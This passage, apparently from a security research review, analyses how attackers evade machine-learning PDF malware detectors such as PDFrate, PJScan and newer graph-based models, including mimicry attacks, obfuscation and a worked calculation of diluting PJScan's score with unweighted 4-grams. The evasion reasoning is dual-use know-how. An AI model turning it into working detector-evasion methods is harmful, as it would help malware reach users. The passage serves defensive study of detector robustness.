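They also tried an attack that wrote important keywords in an alternative spelling, which the PDF format permits but their copy of PDFrate did not recognise. A classifier that used only the four conserved PDFrate features missed every file. The binary version with all 135 features, trained with the conserved ones fixed, still caught 98% of the files. This is good evidence for part of Smutz and Stavrou's argument. Many features can protect a detector even when an attacker hides the most important ones, provided training forces the model to use the rest.

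The binary copy of PDFrate resisted EvadeML without any special training, which surprised Tong and colleagues. Binary features do limit an attacker, since adding a hundred fonts has no more effect than adding one. But EvadeML usually evaded SL2013, whose features are also binary, so this cannot be the full explanation. An improved mimicry attack, which copied the most benign-looking documents and kept only the files that still worked, did evade the binary copy in some cases.

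Detectors trained against unrestricted simulated changes also caught noticeably fewer ordinary malicious files at very low false positive rates, which matter most on real traffic. Keeping the conserved features fixed in the simulations reduced this loss but did not always remove it.

### PJScan and the visibility of disguised code

Šrndić writes that disguising a script's text has little effect on PJScan because the code "remains very conspicuous at the lexical level". This holds only if PJScan obtains the malicious code, the disguise leaves enough of the code's typical token patterns in place, and harmless scripts rarely contain the same patterns.

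The argument for PJScan's robustness works well for obfuscation that changes only names and string contents, since neither affects SpiderMonkey's tokens. Heavier obfuscation often adds function calls, assignments and string operations, which are the patterns with the highest weights in PJScan's model. A script that decodes itself before running may therefore look more like known malware than a simple script would.

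The results with Adobe Reader's extractor support this, since PJScan caught over 94% of the malicious files once it had the scripts that Reader was about to run. However, the attackers who wrote those files had disguised their code to evade antivirus signatures, and probably not to evade a detector based on token sequences.

The argument fails when the visible script only starts a program stored elsewhere, as in the 11 near-identical attacks that PJScan missed. The hidden program's tokens may be very conspicuous, but PJScan never processes them.

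Visible code can also become less conspicuous through additions, because of the way PJScan scales its vectors. For a plain sphere, a file's overlap with the centre is

*x*·*c* = *s*/√*k*

where *k* is the number of different 4-grams in the file and *s* is the sum of the centre's weights for them. If someone adds *m* new 4-grams that have no weight in the model, *s* stays the same and the overlap falls to *s*/√(*k* + *m*). The malicious file closest to the centre in Šrndić's example had about 134 different 4-grams. With 402 more of this kind, the total would be four times as high and the overlap would be half as large.

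In principle, there are many such 4-grams, since one of PJScan's models gave weight to only 4,055 of about 57 million possible ones. Adding ordinary code would not have this effect, because it would add high-weighted patterns and increase *s*. Whether adding such 4-grams moves a file outside the sphere depends on the radius. The calculation shows that unusual additions can make an obfuscated script look less malicious to PJScan even if every original token remains.

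Šrndić defends features based on short sequences more formally. Earlier research had shown that exact evasion of such features is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. He adds that researchers widely believe approximate solutions are also difficult in practice.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many individual cases may be easy. An attacker also does not need to match a benign profile exactly, only to produce a script that falls outside PJScan's sphere. As with SL2013's kernel, the difficulty of finding an ideal solution is little evidence that a workable one is hard to find.

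The condition that harmless scripts look different from malicious ones is also doubtful, because PJScan mostly detects whether a document contains a real program. A company that obfuscates the code in its own PDF forms to protect it would also make those forms more conspicuous to PJScan.

### The same questions for newer detectors

Sharmila and Tiwari's PDFInspect (2026) shares several of PDFrate's assumptions. It reads files with parsing libraries, which should make it harder for an attacker to change the features by adding text that no viewer reads. But an attacker can still add real pages and images or change the metadata, and many of its 170 features measure these things. Its new measures of text may give an attacker more to imitate, but the PDFrate experiments suggest that extra features help only if the trained model uses them when the stronger ones look benign. The 99.3% accuracy of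 its best model on a large collection of files doesn't show that the model uses them this way, since PDFrate was just as accurate on files that nobody had altered to evade it.

The 2025 detector by Liu and colleagues handles some of the older attacks better. It encodes the content of each object as well as the references between objects, so it can distinguish a malicious script from a harmless greeting at the same structural path. But an attacker can still connect benign objects to the graph. If the neural network averages information over all the objects, a large benign document could dilute the signal from a few malicious ones. A network that can react strongly to a single object would be less vulnerable to this, but might raise more false alarms.
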